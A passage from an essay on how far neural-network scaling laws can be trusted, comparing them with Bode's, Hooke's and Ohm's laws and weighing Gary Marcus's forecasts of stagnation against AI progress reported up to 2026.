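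The formula had no mechanism behind it but made two accurate forecasts, one of them for a planet almost twice as far away as any in the original data. A later forecast was wrong by 29 per cent. A scaling fit that has passed one or two tests at a larger scale could fail in the same way.

Scaling fits have better support than Bode's formula had. Astronomers had only one solar system with a handful of planets, whereas researchers can train new networks whenever they can afford to. Different groups have found similar curves in text, images and particle physics, so the general shape is very unlikely to be an accident. The constants have much less support because they change with the training recipe, whereas Kepler's exponent of 3/2 is the same for every planet.

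Hooke's and Ohm's laws are closer precedents. Under Hooke's law, a spring's stretch is proportional to the pull on it, but the stiffness of each kind of spring has to be measured, and the law fails if the pull is too strong. Under Ohm's law, the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage, but the law fails in a lamp filament that heats up as the current grows. Engineers rely on both laws because they know roughly where each one fails. These precedents support using scaling fits within tested limits, but not assuming that a curve will continue indefinitely.

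Selection can happen within deep learning too. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of networks do not follow a simple law, or do not appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Researchers who try many plots and publish only the straight ones will make networks look more lawful than they are. Counting every case, as Lourie, Hu and Cho did with the 46 tasks, avoids this problem. A similar count for loss would have to include the fits that researchers abandoned.

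### Why "merely phenomenological" is not a reproach

When Marcus contrasts empirical generalisations with physical laws, he assumes that physical laws are more dependable. Cartwright would say that phenomenological laws are more dependable, because people have tested them directly in the situations they describe. Even if she is wrong, the law of gravitation does not by itself determine how any particular body moves. Astronomers who used it to calculate the path of Uranus got the wrong answer because they did not know about Neptune.

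Defenders can agree that the fits are phenomenological and still deny that this makes them second-rate. An engineer who has measured an amplifier knows more about its gain than a theorist who has only calculated it. Similarly, a developer who has trained forty well-tuned models knows more about the next one than anyone could learn from current theory. However, the forty models are evidence only about their own recipe, and the success of other people's fits does not show that the curve would still hold with a different optimiser or different data.

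Lourie and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from practice. In one study, scores on a test of common-sense reasoning rose and fell as the loss improved. In another study, which used some of the same training text but set up the test differently, the scores followed a clean curve. The researchers advise investigators to check with plots and statistical diagnostics that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it.

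This also helps to settle a complaint in Marcus's newsletter. He says that defenders once spoke of a single scaling law but now have three, covering the initial training on text, the further training that follows it (post-training), and the computing time a model spends on each problem. Marcus sees this as a retreat, but on Cartwright's view we should expect it, because a different arrangement produces a different regularity.

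But he is right that the old law's credibility does not extend to the new ones. He notes that in OpenAI's own results for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, extra computing time helped with some kinds of problems and not others. He also objects that "scaling" used to mean a precise forecast and now often means only that a model will get better by some unknown amount. Such a vague claim lacks the precision that was the scaling fits' main advantage over other claims about AI.

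### Forecasts of stagnation and the models of 2026

In November 2024 Marcus strongly suspected that pure scaling had reached diminishing returns. In February 2025 he wrote that it had failed and companies were making only mild improvements, without solving the core problems of unreliability and poor reasoning. Coveney and Succi wrote in July 2025 that GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model, showed no substantial gains in mathematics and science.

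As forecasts of AI's abilities, these have proved poor. By late 2026, models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Reliability has also improved, though it is far from solved. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

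Marcus (2026) denies that this refutes him, because his 2022 essay concerned only the pure scaling of language models and current systems also rely on symbolic tools. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run the code it writes. In another newsletter, he concedes that the essay did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, might work. His narrower claim, that scaling alone would not be enough, may be true, but it is hard to test because developers have never increased scale without also improving their data, training methods or tools.

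The disappointments Marcus reported in 2024 did not count against the scaling fits either, since the fits predict diminishing returns. Showing that a fit had failed would require comparing a model's loss with the forecast. Marcus relied instead on reports that new models were less capable than people had hoped, and he had already pointed out that the fits do not measure capability.

The same reasoning applies to the successes. The fits describe the loss after training on text, but much of the later progress also drew on other methods. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Another was giving models more time and tools when they answer. Coveney and Succi contrast GPT-4.5, which depended mainly on scale, with OpenAI's o3, which had further training in reasoning. If the loss curve had bent in 2025 and each new model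 had come out slightly worse than forecast, these other methods might still have produced most of the progress that followed. The progress is therefore only weak evidence that the curve held.

In a more recent essay, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. Lockwood's commentary calls this a reinterpretation of the scaling laws, like the reinterpretations of Moore's law that kept it in use after its original form began to fail. The increase may well be real, but it is a trend over time across many training recipes, and it could continue even if the fit for any one of them failed.
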